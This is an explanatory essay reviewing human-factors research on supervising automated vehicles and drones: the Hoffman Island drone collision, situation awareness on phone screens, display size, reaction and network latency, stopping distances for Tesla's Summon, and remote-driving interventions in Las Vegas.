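When people walk or move their heads, near objects shift against far ones, which helps them judge depth. A supervisor usually stands still and loses this cue. They can also steer the wrong way when the drone faces them, because its right is then their left. A supervisor who has been watching an automatic flight and suddenly takes over has to work out which way the drone is facing before they can steer it away from anything.

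Direct sight can add a lot to automation. Murray and colleagues describe an experiment with a steerable parachute that carried cargo to a landing spot. When it steered itself, the parachute landed within 17.7 metres of the target half the time. With a human operator who could see the parachute, the target and the surroundings, that distance fell to 10.4 metres. The automatic system also could not detect objects around the landing spot, and a person sometimes had to step in to prevent a collision. The operators found depth harder to judge when they were not lined up with the target.

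### The Hoffman Island collision

On the evening of 21 September 2017, a 58-year-old man launched a DJI Phantom 4 from the Brooklyn shore to fly it "over the ocean". He flew for fun and had no pilot's certificate, which hobbyists didn't need. He had made 38 flights in the previous 30 days, but his only training was the tutorials in DJI's app.

The drone took off at 19:11, climbed to 292 feet (89 metres) and headed south-west towards Hoffman Island, about 2.5 miles (4 km) away. On the way it paused over the ship channel and turned about, probably so the pilot could look around through the camera.

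At 19:14 two US Army Black Hawk helicopters crossed in front of him from right to left, about a mile away. The drone was half a mile beyond them in the same direction. He later told the NTSB that he had not seen or heard them, although he knew helicopters flew there all the time.

At 19:19:15 he pressed the return-to-home button, and the drone turned and started flying itself back. By then the helicopters had also turned and were heading west towards their base in New Jersey at about 300 feet. Thirty-six seconds after he pressed the button, the app warned that the battery had only enough charge to fly straight home. The drone was near the limit of its controller's range, and its data link dropped out for about nine seconds. The link returned just before the collision, and the log ends at 19:20:17.

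The co-pilot of the leading helicopter saw the drone appear close by and immediately tried to descend, but there wasn't enough time. The drone struck a main rotor blade, leaving a dent 1.5 inches (4 cm) long, and broke apart. Army mechanics later found debris in the fan of the engine's oil cooler. The helicopter landed safely and nobody was hurt.

The pilot, on the shore, had lost the signal and assumed the drone would come home as programmed. After about half an hour he decided it had malfunctioned and fallen into the water, and five days later he bought another. He learned of the collision only when the NTSB contacted him. It had traced him through DJI's sales records and a serial number on a motor recovered from the helicopter.

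Two temporary restrictions banned drones there that evening, one for the UN General Assembly and one for a presidential visit to Bedminster, New Jersey. The second covered a circle 30 nautical miles in radius. He took off about a third of a nautical mile outside it and flew in. He told the NTSB that he relied on the app to know whether he could fly, and that it had given no warning.

DJI had turned that warning off. In August it learned of a fault that sometimes stopped authorised users from unlocking restricted areas, and it disabled the display of temporary restrictions until it could fix the problem in October. It had a decent reason, since the fault was interfering with firefighting and other authorised flights, and it had always described the feature as advisory. But it did not notify users, and a map with the restrictions turned off looks the same as a map of unrestricted sky. This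 pilot would probably have missed the warning anyway, because his tablet had no mobile data connection and could have shown the restrictions only if it had downloaded them beforehand.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the pilot's decision to fly the drone farther away than he could see, which left him unable to spot the helicopter and keep clear of it. His incomplete knowledge of the rules contributed. A person with normal eyesight can just make out a Phantom 4, which is about 13 inches (33 cm) across, at roughly 1.1 km. Hoffman Island was almost four times as far away. At dusk he might have seen the drone's lights from farther off, but he would have struggled to judge its distance or direction of travel from them.

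When the helicopters crossed in front of him, the sky was clear and they were a mile away, so he could probably have seen them if he had looked up. According to the NTSB, he was following the drone only on the tablet's map. If he had kept the drone close enough to watch directly, he would have had a reason to look at the sky. For the last minute of the flight, the drone was flying itself while he watched a map that showed where it was but not what was coming towards it.

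## Situation awareness through a phone screen

Researchers have a name for what the pilot at Hoffman Island lacked: situation awareness. The most cited account of it comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who developed it with military pilots. She divides it into three levels: perceiving what is around the machine, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. (Her levels have nothing to do with SAE International's levels of automation.)

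### The bollard at each level

Suppose a supervisor's car starts reversing towards a bollard 1 metre behind it. To perceive the situation, the supervisor must notice the bollard and notice that the car has begun to move. To understand it, they must grasp that the bollard is in the car's path and only a metre away. Mutzenich and colleagues, who apply Endsley's scheme to driving, put an object's presence at the first level and its distance at the second. To foresee what happens next, the supervisor must realise that the car will hit the bollard, and how soon. At 2 km/h, a slow reversing speed, the car covers the metre in 1.8 seconds.

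Predicting what will happen next is harder for a supervisor than for an ordinary driver, who knows which way they intend to turn. The supervisor also has to predict what the software will do, such as whether the car will swing left as it leaves the bay or stop by itself for a bollard. Someone who has watched it stop for twenty other obstacles would reasonably expect it to stop for the bollard. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) cites research in which operators' awareness fell as their trust in automation rose, because they paid less attention.

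The scheme helps sort failures. A supervisor indoors may fail at the first level because the app lacks a 360-degree view and doesn't show a bollard. Another may see the bollard but fail at the second level by mistaking a one-metre gap for three metres. An owner who stands beside the car, sees everything and trusts it to brake fails at the third. These failures need different remedies, since another camera would help the first supervisor but not the owner beside the car.

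It is less clear that people go through the levels in order. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) asked ten British drivers to watch eight videos filmed from a moving car on motorways, A roads, country lanes and residential streets. Half of the videos each person saw had an inset from a rear camera. When a video stopped, the participant was asked to say aloud what was happening and what would happen next. The researchers transcribed the answers and sorted them into themes.

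Study participants mixed comprehension and prediction instead of finishing one before starting the other. Similarly, a driver who notices a ball rolling into the road is probably already thinking that a child may follow it.

The study had only ten participants, and it shows what they mentioned after watching a video but not whether they were right. Its trial run may be more useful here. The trial also had ten participants, who were unsure what to say and gave thin answers, so the researchers added a worked example for the main study. Car owners get a similarly vague task when a manual tells them to watch the car continually. They may need to know what to look for, such as low posts, gates and the sweep of the front bumper.

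The researchers excluded phones and tablets and removed the sound. Participants watched without having to act on what they saw. Someone supervising a car by phone sees a smaller picture and has to act on it while the car is moving.

### What a camera feed removes and adds

A camera shows the operator only part of the machine's surroundings. *Human-Robot Interface*, a review for the US Army by Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006), describes this as a "keyhole" effect. To see more, the operator has to turn the camera or switch to another one, and then remember what the previous view contained. During the search of the World Trade Center ruins in 2001, a robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator couldn't tell from the video what was wrong.

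A narrow view also makes it harder to judge a vehicle's speed and the time left before a collision. Wide-angle lenses show more of the scene but compress it, so the vehicle seems faster than it is. Chen and colleagues note that drivers usually respond by slowing down, which is a fairly safe mistake. A Summon supervisor can't slow the car, and may learn to ignore how fast it seems if it always looks too fast.

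A single camera also flattens the scene, so the viewer has to judge distance from shadows, perspective, overlap, and the familiar sizes of objects. According to Chen and colleagues, the flattening is worse for ground robots than for aircraft because ground robots carry their cameras low. Bollards come in many heights, so on a screen a short one nearby can look much like a taller one farther away.

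It's hard to say whether a supervisor will underestimate or overestimate distances. Chen and colleagues report that people underestimate distances more in virtual environments than in real ones, which would make a supervisor stop the machine too early. But in the drone experiment by Murray and colleagues, live video led more students to overestimate the gap. A supervisor with a metre to spare therefore can't count on erring on the safe side.

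Sound and felt motion matter most when something is going wrong. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, reported that soldiers who tested robotic vehicles liked the map software but wanted to hear what was going on around the vehicle and have a better sense of the terrain. Soldiers driving a Humvee can feel it bogging down in sand, but those at the remote controls could not. Linkov and Vanžura add that a remote driver can't feel slope, speed or the weight of the load. The driver can read the speed from a display, but has to keep looking away from the road to do so.

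Relaying sound to the phone would only partly replace what a driver hears inside the car. Mutzenich and colleagues note in their review that relayed sound is of lower quality and has to be heard over the noise around the operator. A scrape that would be obvious inside the car might be inaudible through a phone speaker in a busy car park.

A feed can also show things that no bystander sees. A camera on the car's tail can show the ground behind the rear bumper to a supervisor standing at its nose. A camera can also be closer than the supervisor to what is happening, which is probably why video helped the drone students at 50 metres. Linkov and Vanžura cite work in which operators recognised objects from farther away when they had more cameras.

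Mutzenich and colleagues expect vehicle sensors to improve some parts of a remote operator's awareness by highlighting things that people overlook, but this only works for things the software has detected. The car is about to hit the bollard because the software hasn't detected it, so a drawing of only the detected obstacles would leave it out, while plain video would still show it. Unprocessed video may therefore be more useful than a tidier picture for catching the car's mistakes.

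### Large and small screens

It seems obvious that a phone is too small for this job. Armies have tested the idea, since soldiers on foot don't want to carry a large display. Redden (2009), in *Scaling robotic displays*, had trainee officers at Fort Benning, Georgia, drive a TALON, a small tracked robot, through navigation exercises with three displays:

- a 6.5-inch screen, with the driving picture above and a map below
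- a 3.5-inch screen on which the soldier switched between the picture and the map
- a 3.5-inch screen with the same switch, plus a belt that vibrated to indicate direction.

The soldiers navigated equally well with the large screen and with the small screen plus belt. They did worse with the small screen alone.

This suggests that switching caused most of the drop in performance, because soldiers with the belt had the same small picture and performed well. The large screen's picture may not have been much larger. If both screens had the 4:3 shape common at the time and the split was even, the upper half of the large screen was slightly shorter than the whole small screen. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because no soldier used a small split screen or a large one that needed switching, and the belt gave soldiers extra help besides sparing them a look at the map.

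In a later field study at the same base, *Robotic Displays for Dismounted Warfighters*, Oron-Gilad, Redden and Minkov (2011) gave 31 soldiers three display devices. The soldiers drove a ground robot and gathered intelligence from a remote vehicle's video feed. The type of display made no significant difference to the driving, but it did affect the intelligence tasks, which required soldiers to use the video together with a digital map.

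Oron-Gilad and colleagues concluded that a 4.3-inch video window is adequate for both jobs. They had more doubts about helmet-mounted displays that cover one eye, so part of the effect may come from the type of device rather than its size. The study found no significant difference in driving, but with 31 participants it could have missed a modest one.

*The effect of display size on performance of operational tasks with UAVs* (Minkov, Perry and Oron-Gilad, 2007) reports an earlier Israeli experiment in which 20 soldiers with little drone experience used three displays for simulated navigation and target detection. Whether the display mattered depended on the task, and the soldiers could do some tasks equally well on a smaller display by exerting more mental effort. Someone fetching the car in the rain with an armful of shopping may have less reason to make that effort than soldiers in an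 experiment.

*Large displays enhance spatial knowledge of a virtual environment* (Bakdash, Augustyn and Proffitt, 2006) cites research in which people did better at several spatial tasks on physically large displays, even when the small ones filled just as much of their view. Holding a phone closer to the face may therefore not fully make up for its small screen.

On balance, a small screen does little harm to driving by video, but it makes it harder to search the picture for things or combine it with a map. Supervising Summon looks more like these tasks than like driving, because the supervisor searches the picture for whatever the car has missed.

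A phone with a 6.1-inch screen shows a widescreen video about 2.9 inches from corner to corner when held upright, and about 5.2 inches when turned on its side. The video can therefore be well below the 4.3-inch size that the soldiers found adequate or comfortably above it, depending on how the app lays out the picture and how the supervisor holds the phone. Showing several feeds at once makes each one smaller still.

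### How long awareness takes to build

People can recognise the gist of a scene after seeing it for 20 milliseconds, but they need far longer to know where everything is. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's position. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants rebuilt the final scene by placing cars on a plan of the road, and marked each car's speed relative to their own.

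Longer clips made the layouts more accurate, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Mutzenich and colleagues' review gives this range as 7 to 20 seconds. Judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, so the time needed for those is unknown. Participants also glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on. Lu and colleagues think that people first took in the overall pattern and then turned to individual cars.

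Other estimates are in the same range. In a pilot for that study, seven people pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over the driving, and 12 seconds was generally enough. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate in *Take over!* that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness. Mutzenich and colleagues cite about 8 seconds for drivers to become aware of hidden or developing hazards.

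All of these are much longer than the 1.8 seconds in the bollard example, but that comparison leaves out the time the supervisor has before the car moves. The Summon app shows the camera pictures before the supervisor chooses a destination, so they can study the scene for 12 seconds before pressing the button. A careful person could perceive the bollard, and perhaps judge its distance, while the car is still parked, but they can't see which way it will turn until it moves.

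The figures matter more once the car is under way. At Summon's top speed of 13 km/h, it travels 25 metres in 7 seconds. A supervisor who looks away and back may need most of that distance to recover the full picture. Relative speed is the slowest part to judge, and it's what the supervisor needs in order to tell whether an approaching SUV will reach the car. (Someone called back by an alert has the same problem, with less warning.)

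I wouldn't apply the exact numbers to a car park. Traffic there is slower and often sparser, which should shorten the time, but pedestrians and reversing cars can come from any direction, whereas the cars in the clips stayed in their lanes at constant speeds. Participants also had an easier display to use than a phone. They sat about 65 cm from a 24-inch monitor, which filled about 44 degrees of their view, and the clips included mirrors. A 6.1-inch phone at 30 cm fills about 26 degrees when held sideways and only 12 when upright.

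### Bird's-eye views

The first results for bird's-eye views were discouraging, although such a view seems like a natural answer to the keyhole problem because it shows the car and everything around it in one picture. In a 2023 study by Boker and Lanir, 150 people recruited online watched such views without controlling anything, and the bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to notice.

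Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, wanted to know whether this held for people who were actually driving. They had 18 people, mostly students, steer a car-sized vehicle by remote control around a course in a car park. The course included a parking space marked by cones, a tight turn, a chicane and a stop line. Each person drove it once with each of three views on a 24-inch monitor. One showed ordinary camera pictures. Another showed the surroundings from above as a cloud of points from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The third combined the front camera with a lidar view from overhead. These are the average results:

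| View | Lap time | Collisions per lap | Distance from stop line | Distance from centre of parking space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 149 s | 1.5 | 45 cm | 152 cm |
| Lidar | 168 s | 1.9 | 28 cm | 187 cm |
| Camera and lidar | 144 s | 1.6 | 27 cm | 145 cm |

Drivers rated the combined view most usable, and Kuczma and colleagues conclude that it "maximizes safety margins". Their driving data do not support this, because collision counts did not differ significantly between any of the views. The only significant difference in driving was that people finished faster with the combined view than with lidar alone. The researchers also removed outliers before comparing the views, which is standard practice but may have discarded some of the worst driving.

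More strikingly, people did badly with every view. Although they had practised on the course for as long as they liked, in good light and with very little video delay, they still hit something more than once per lap and stopped about a metre and a half or more from the centre of the parking space. Part of this is surely due to the difficulty of steering by remote control, which a Summon supervisor doesn't have to do. But the results give little reason to think that people can judge a one-metre gap reliably from a screen, and this screen was far larger than a phone.

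The earlier study may be the better guide to Summon because its participants only watched. Each time people steer, they see how the picture changes and learn how the view relates to the ground. Someone supervising the software sees the picture change without knowing why.

The combined view would also be hard to fit on a phone because it needs room for two pictures. Making the supervisor switch between them would recreate the arrangement that gave the soldiers at Fort Benning trouble. A single overhead picture would fit better and would at least fill the gaps around the car, but it would need to include low objects. Kuczma and colleagues kept their lidar picture readable by filtering out the ground with a height threshold of 20 cm, and a filter like that could erase a kerb.

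### Warnings on the screen and on the skin

A supervisor watching a video closely may miss a warning next to it. Chen and colleagues call this narrowing of attention "cognitive tunnelling" and cite an experiment in which operators were more prone to it with an immersive view from the vehicle than with a wider view from outside.

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) built a prototype remote-assistance screen for a touch tablet and tried it with 14 experienced remote operators. The middle of the screen shows the vehicle and its surroundings from outside. A bar along the top shows notices about the road and the vehicle, and whether the software or the human is in control. The operator chooses commands such as "bypass from left", and the vehicle does the steering.

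This tablet is closer to a phone than three monitors are, but it is part of a workstation with a steering wheel and separate camera screens. The operator also has time to read a status bar, because they are giving remote assistance, often to a vehicle that is already waiting. A supervisor of a moving car has to look away from the obstacle to read one.

Vibration avoids this competition for the eyes. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 18 people who monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds of calm, up to three other vehicles closed in from around 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Participants followed events on three 48-inch monitors, through a vest with 40 small vibrating motors, or with both. The position of the vibration showed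 each threat's direction.

Afterwards they rated their own awareness. The average scores for the car were 21.3 with the monitors alone, 23.7 with the vest alone and 25.5 with both. For the drone they were 16.0, 21.5 and 21.5, in the same order. Ratings were significantly higher with the vest than without it, and significantly lower for the drone than for the car. The vest did not make the job feel significantly harder.

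The drone result is plausible, since threats to a drone can come from above and below as well as from the sides. But the drone task also had 14 possible threat positions, compared with eight for the car, and a more complicated vibration code, so the gap doesn't measure the difficulty of drones alone.

A bigger problem is that the scores are self-ratings. Participants reported how many vehicles had approached and from where, but the analysis compares how aware they felt rather than how accurate their reports were. Linkov and Vanžura describe work by Endsley in which self-ratings did not match objective tests of awareness. She concluded that self-ratings measure confidence, and that low awareness combined with high confidence might be especially dangerous. A vest that made people feel well informed without informing them would therefore score well in this experiment.

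A phone can also vibrate, which might prompt a supervisor to look up, though it can't easily indicate a direction the way 40 motors around the body can. Like the drawing of detected obstacles, vibration can only warn of what the machine has detected. The vest worked because the simulator had the position of every threat. The car in our example hasn't detected the bollard, so the phone wouldn't vibrate. The belt at Fort Benning had an easier task because it only had to indicate which way to go.

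### Dividing attention between the screen and the scene

Remote operators have to keep track of both their own surroundings and the vehicle's. Linkov and Vanžura consider the ability to divide attention between the two an important skill. Mutzenich and colleagues cite studies in which operators dropped every other task for up to 30% of the time in order to gain or regain awareness.

A Summon supervisor standing outside sees the same car park directly and on the screen, but from different angles. They can check the screen against what they see around them, but they have to translate between the two views. When the car faces them, left and right are swapped in the forward camera's picture, as they are with a drone facing its operator. The supervisor may also be standing in a lane where other people are driving, so they have to give some of their attention to avoiding traffic.

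The phone itself is another distraction. Linkov and Vanžura list research in which phone calls reduced drivers' awareness, and hearing a text message arrive reduced it for the next 10 to 30 seconds. Those drivers didn't need their phones to drive, whereas a supervisor is already holding and watching the phone, and a message may appear on top of the picture.

A supervisor can sensibly use the screen before the car moves and watch the car directly once it starts. While the car is parked, they have time to study the camera views and find anything hidden behind the bodywork. Once it is moving, direct sight gives them a wider view and better depth perception. This ought to work for a fixed obstacle such as a bollard. But a supervisor standing in front of the car could miss a child who walks behind it after it has started, because the child would be visible only on the screen and the supervisor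 would by then be looking at the car.

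## Reaction time and stopping distance

A supervisor who looks in the right place at the right moment still needs time to stop the car, and several owners told NHTSA that they didn't have enough. Whether anyone could have stopped those cars in time depends on their speed, their distance from the obstacle, and the short, successive delays between the hazard appearing and the brakes engaging.

### From hazard to standstill

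Suppose a supervisor is indoors, watching the phone while the car reverses towards the bollard. Before the car stands still:

- the camera has to capture the bollard and the phone has to show it (video delay)
- the supervisor has to notice it
- the supervisor has to decide that the car won't stop by itself
- the thumb has to leave the button
- the release signal has to reach the car and set off the brakes (command delay)
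- the brakes have to stop the car.

The car keeps rolling at its original speed through the first five steps. If they take t seconds in total and the speed is v, it covers v × t metres. Then it brakes. A car that slows at a steady rate a needs v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed meanwhile is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a) metres. The whole distance is:

d = v × t + v²/(2a)

Doubling the speed doubles the distance the car travels before it starts braking and quadruples the braking distance. At parking speeds, the braking distance is so short that nearly all of the stopping distance comes from the delays before braking. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it planned to look at "app connectivity delays resulting in increased stopping distance", which add to the distance travelled before braking.

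Somebody watching the car directly avoids the video delay, and a driver in the seat also avoids most of the command delay. Nobody avoids the human steps in the middle. Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of research on remote driving, put an operator's response time at anywhere from 0.2 to 3 seconds. (Someone who has looked away may need longer still to rebuild a picture of the scene.)

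Deciding is probably the step that varies most. A driver who sees a bollard behind their car brakes, but a Summon supervisor expects the software to brake and so is inclined to wait and see whether it does. If the car normally starts braking half a metre from an obstacle, the supervisor can't tell that it has failed to brake until it is that close. At 2 km/h, that leaves 0.8 seconds for the whole chain. If the video and the release signal together take half a second, the supervisor has 0.3 seconds to notice, decide and let go.

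### The bollard at different speeds

The figures below assume a total delay of 1.5 seconds, constant speed until the brakes act, and then braking at 3 m/s². These inputs are illustrative because nobody has published the real ones for Summon. Braking at 3 m/s² is a firm stop, since Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, count any braking above 2.5 m/s² as harsh.

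| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km/h | 0.83 m | 0.05 m | 0.88 m |
| 5 km/h | 2.08 m | 0.32 m | 2.40 m |
| 13 km/h | 5.42 m | 2.17 m | 7.59 m |

At 2 km/h, the car stops about 12 cm short of the bollard. With another 0.3 seconds of latency, it needs 1.05 metres to stop, so it touches the bollard. The total delay can be at most 1.7 seconds at this speed if the car is to stop in time. At 5 km/h, it would have to be less than half a second, which is hardly possible for a person with a phone.

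The last row is for Summon's top speed on the newer cars. NHTSA asked Tesla for the feature's speed and deceleration thresholds but published neither. At that speed, braking at 3 m/s² takes more than 2 metres, so the car would hit the bollard even if the user reacted instantly. A car leaving its bay won't be going that fast after one metre, but it could be by the time it reaches another bollard across the car park.

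Harder braking barely shortens the stopping distance at low speeds. Braking at 8 m/s², roughly an emergency stop on dry tarmac, reduces the distance at 2 km/h from 0.88 to 0.85 metres.

Assuming a constant speed can overstate the stopping distance, because a parked car starts from rest. If it accelerates gently, at 0.5 m/s², and the supervisor reacts to its first movement, it stops after about 0.58 metres instead of 0.88. But the supervisor asked for that movement, so they have no reason to react to it unless they already know about the bollard.

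The next table uses the same formula to compare the three places from which a person might supervise. It assumes that everyone takes one second to notice, decide and move a thumb or foot. It adds 0.2 seconds of video delay for the person indoors and 0.3 seconds of command delay for anyone using the phone.

| Position | Total delay | Distance at 2 km/h | Distance at 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors with the phone | 1.5 s | 0.88 m | 2.40 m |
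| Beside the car with the phone | 1.3 s | 0.77 m | 2.13 m |
| In the driver's seat | 1.0 s | 0.61 m | 1.71 m |

On these assumptions, speed affects stopping distance far more than the supervisor's location does. All three people stop the car before it hits the bollard at 2 km/h, but none of them do at 5 km/h. Moving the supervisor from the sofa to the driver's seat shortens the stopping distance by a little over 25 cm at 2 km/h, while slowing the car from 5 to 2 km/h shortens it by a metre and a half for the supervisor on the sofa.

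The comparison is generous to the person indoors, because it assumes that they see the bollard as soon as the others do.

### How engineers measure the delay

Engineers measure delay separately in each direction. Glass-to-glass latency is the time from an event in front of the camera to its appearance on the operator's screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the time from when the operator moves a control to when the vehicle makes the matching movement.

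Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the command and video delays on a research car in a Luxembourg car park, with the operator in a nearby building. To measure the command delay, they fixed one gyroscope to the operator's steering wheel and another to the car's, and recorded when each wheel began to turn. The two clocks had to agree, so they synchronised them by GPS to within about 13 millionths of a second. To measure the video delay, they placed a small light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the operator's monitor.

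Over a commercial 5G network, the median delay was 190 milliseconds for video and 311 for commands, or about half a second in total. Over 4G, the total was 18 milliseconds longer. The network accounted for about 25 milliseconds of the half-second. Most of the rest came from the camera, at around 120 milliseconds, and the steering mechanism, at around 270. The researchers estimated these two figures by subtracting the parts they could measure. A faster phone network would therefore reduce this car's delay only slightly.

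The steering figure also depends heavily on the method. A year earlier, in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025), Provost, Hawlader and colleagues reported median command delays of 768 to 931 milliseconds. They recorded when a magnet on each wheel passed a fixed sensor, so any lag in the car's steering before that point counted as delay. The gyroscopes instead detect the start of the movement. For stopping a car, the relevant moment is when the brakes start to slow it, which neither method measures.

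Video delay seems more consistent between research teams. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) mostly measured 150 to 160 milliseconds from camera to screen in a laboratory in Modena. They added up to 20 milliseconds for the network and concluded that the "total end-to-end latency" suited safe remote driving. But that total leaves out the time the car takes to carry out a command, which was the larger part of the delay in Luxembourg. They also compressed the video differently in the laboratory and on the road, so the total combines measurements from two systems.

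Older systems and busier networks have longer delays. Kamtam and colleagues cite a 14-mile (23 km) drive in Scotland in which video sent over 4G arrived 648 milliseconds late on average, or 563 milliseconds late at a lower resolution.

None of these figures is for Summon. Its command delay could be shorter than the Luxembourg car's, because a car using Summon has to brake rather than turn its wheels against the ground. It could also be longer, because the command comes from an ordinary phone instead of a purpose-built station. NHTSA asked Tesla what limits it sets on latency, but Tesla wanted to keep some material secret, including details of how the feature "operates and transmits data". An outsider could get a fair estimate of the delay by filming a thumb on the phone and a wheel of the car in the same slow-motion shot.

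### The 250 to 300 millisecond threshold

Kamtam and colleagues conclude that the total delay in remote driving should preferably stay below 250 or 300 milliseconds. Below 170 milliseconds, delay has little effect on the driver. Between 300 and 500, driving becomes difficult even at low speed, and above 700 it is nearly impossible. By this standard, the Luxembourg car is hard to drive.

The threshold is a reasonable summary of inconsistent evidence. One study in the review found control impossible with a delay of 300 milliseconds, while another gave a limit of 600 milliseconds for low speeds with several cameras. An industry requirement for vehicles travelling at up to 250 km/h allows 5 milliseconds in each direction. These sources cover different speeds and tasks, so some disagreement is expected.

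It also applies to a different job, remote driving, where delay causes trouble mainly through steering. The driver turns the wheel, sees no response, turns it further, and then has to correct a swerve. A Summon supervisor sends a single command and can't overcorrect, so delay only adds to the distance the car travels before it stops. An extra 300 milliseconds adds 17 cm at 2 km/h, 42 cm at 5 km/h and 1.08 metres at 13 km/h. At a crawl, a supervisor with 3 metres to spare could tolerate a delay that a remote driver couldn't, but with only a few centimetres to spare, even 250 milliseconds is too long.

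The 300-millisecond threshold also leaves out the operator's response time. Kamtam and colleagues list it among the sources of delay but omit it from their formula for total delay. This makes sense for judging a network, but a reader could easily mistake 300 milliseconds for the time needed to stop the car. In the bollard example, a perfect connection and an instant display would only cut the total from 1.5 seconds to 1.0.

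Kamtam and colleagues consider a late command more alarming than a late picture. In the stopping formula, a tenth of a second of delay adds the same distance whether it affects the command or the picture. But a supervisor can make up for a late picture by looking at the car, and has no such remedy for a late command, even from 3 metres away.

### Steady and varying delay

A person can learn to allow for a steady delay. If the car always travels another 30 cm after the thumb lifts, a supervisor who has noticed this can let go 30 cm early. If the distance is 10 cm on one occasion and 60 cm on the next, no fixed correction works. Letting go early enough for the worst case means stopping too soon nearly every time, and most people would presumably tire of that.

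Kamtam and colleagues report that variation in the delay degrades remote driving more than its length does. Yet many of the experiments they reviewed used a constant delay, which is easier to set up but probably makes people look more capable than they would be on a real network.

The 2025 Luxembourg tests show how an average can mislead. When the car was stationary, Wi-Fi had a lower median command delay than 5G (875 milliseconds against 931), but its delays varied more. The middle half of the Wi-Fi delays spanned 198 milliseconds, compared with 105 for 5G. Provost and colleagues suggest that the steadier connection is often better for control. When the car was moving, between 1.4% and 5.4% of the delays exceeded one second, depending on how they synchronised the clocks.

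In an emergency stop, only the delay at that moment matters. In the bollard example, the car has 0.2 seconds to spare at 2 km/h. According to Kamtam and colleagues, the delay typically fluctuates by up to about 150 milliseconds, and a 4G device takes an average of 40 milliseconds to switch from one mast to another. If both happened during the stop, the car would halt about 1 cm from the bollard.

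A delayed picture also looks the same as a current one. At 13 km/h, a video delay of 0.2 seconds puts the car 70 cm ahead of where the screen shows it, and a delay of 0.6 seconds puts it more than 2 metres ahead. If the delay changes during the session, the supervisor may not be able to tell from the picture. If the connection breaks completely, the car can at least detect this and stop.

When delays reach a second or more, operators often switch to "move and wait", in which they make a small movement, stop, and let the picture catch up. A Summon supervisor could imitate this near obstacles by holding the button in short bursts. This would be slow, and the software would still choose the path, but the supervisor wouldn't need to know the length of the car's delay. Most supervisors get little practice with that delay because they rarely need to stop the car suddenly.

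### 183 interventions in Las Vegas

Good data on how people cope with real delays in real traffic comes from Vay, whose car-sharing service uses remote driving. Hans and Adamy analysed its training drives in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. The remote drivers sat at a workstation with a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and heard the traffic through headphones. The display showed the car's planned path, a one-metre margin on each side, the braking force and the current latency. A safety driver sat in the car and could take over at any time.

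The drives were in daylight and dry weather, on streets with a good connection and speed limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h). Over 14,292 km, the safety drivers intervened 183 times because of the remote driver, or once every 78 km. All 25 remote drivers were still in training and had driven up to 800 km remotely. Each held a US licence and had at least two years' ordinary driving experience.

Hans and Adamy sorted the errors by type. Some drivers braked too late for a sign or failed to stop as a traffic light turned red. Others reacted too late to another road user or an object, or were about to drift out of their lane. Drivers with less than 200 km of experience needed significantly more interventions than the others. The difference was clearest in late braking for signs and late reactions to other road users.

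They also graded each case by what happened or would have happened without the safety driver:

- In 104 cases other road users would have had to react, but not urgently, or the driver would have committed a minor offence such as missing a stop sign.
- In 22 cases somebody else would have had to brake or swerve hard, or the driver would have committed a serious offence such as running a red light.
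- One case carried a significant chance of minor damage to the car, and one a significant chance of major damage.

The remaining 55 cases were presumably in the milder classes. None reached the two grades for likely serious injury or death. Errors that would have damaged a car, which matter most for Summon, were therefore rare, but a street with a painted lane has fewer bollards than a car park.

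Remote drivers still had difficulty braking. In a separate dataset of 2,644 km driven remotely by 20 people, Hans and Adamy found 558 harsh braking events, about one every 5 km. When drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they came to an abrupt standstill 94% of the time. In other cases they braked harder than they needed to, mostly before junctions, which suggests they found it hard to judge how quickly the car was slowing. Of 19 drivers who answered a questionnaire, 11 described braking as a challenge, although 15 of the 19 had driven more than 1,000 km remotely. They blamed the lack of physical feedback and the difficulty of judging distance and speed.

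The experienced drivers coped by acting sooner. One lifted off the accelerator a few metres before braking seemed necessary, and another lined up a stopping-distance marker on the screen with the stop line. A supervisor can likewise let go of the button before they are sure they need to, and can use the second method if the phone screen shows a stopping-distance marker.

Most of the learning took place in roughly the first 400 km, and errors were most common in the first 200 km. A Summon user would need about 420 maximum-length sessions to cover 200 km. At two sessions a day, that would take seven months, and the user would practise watching but not braking.

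The study provides little evidence about latency itself. Hans and Adamy excluded technical failures and don't report the length of the delay in each case, so they can't separate errors caused by lag from those caused by inexperience. The study also covers only a small group of trainees on one system, and Hans works in Vay's operational safety department.

The safety drivers were supervising a car that somebody else controlled, which is close to what a Summon supervisor does. They had a brake pedal, a full view of the street and no video delay, and they stepped in successfully at least 183 times. Someone supervising Summon from indoors, however, sees the car through a screen, as the trainees did. The study counts only appropriate interventions, so it doesn't show how often a safety driver was late.

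### Drone pilots under delay

A drone travels farther during a delay than a slower machine does. At top speed, DJI's Air 2S covers 28.5 metres in a 1.5-second delay, before it begins to slow down. Even in a tenth of a second, it covers 1.9 metres.

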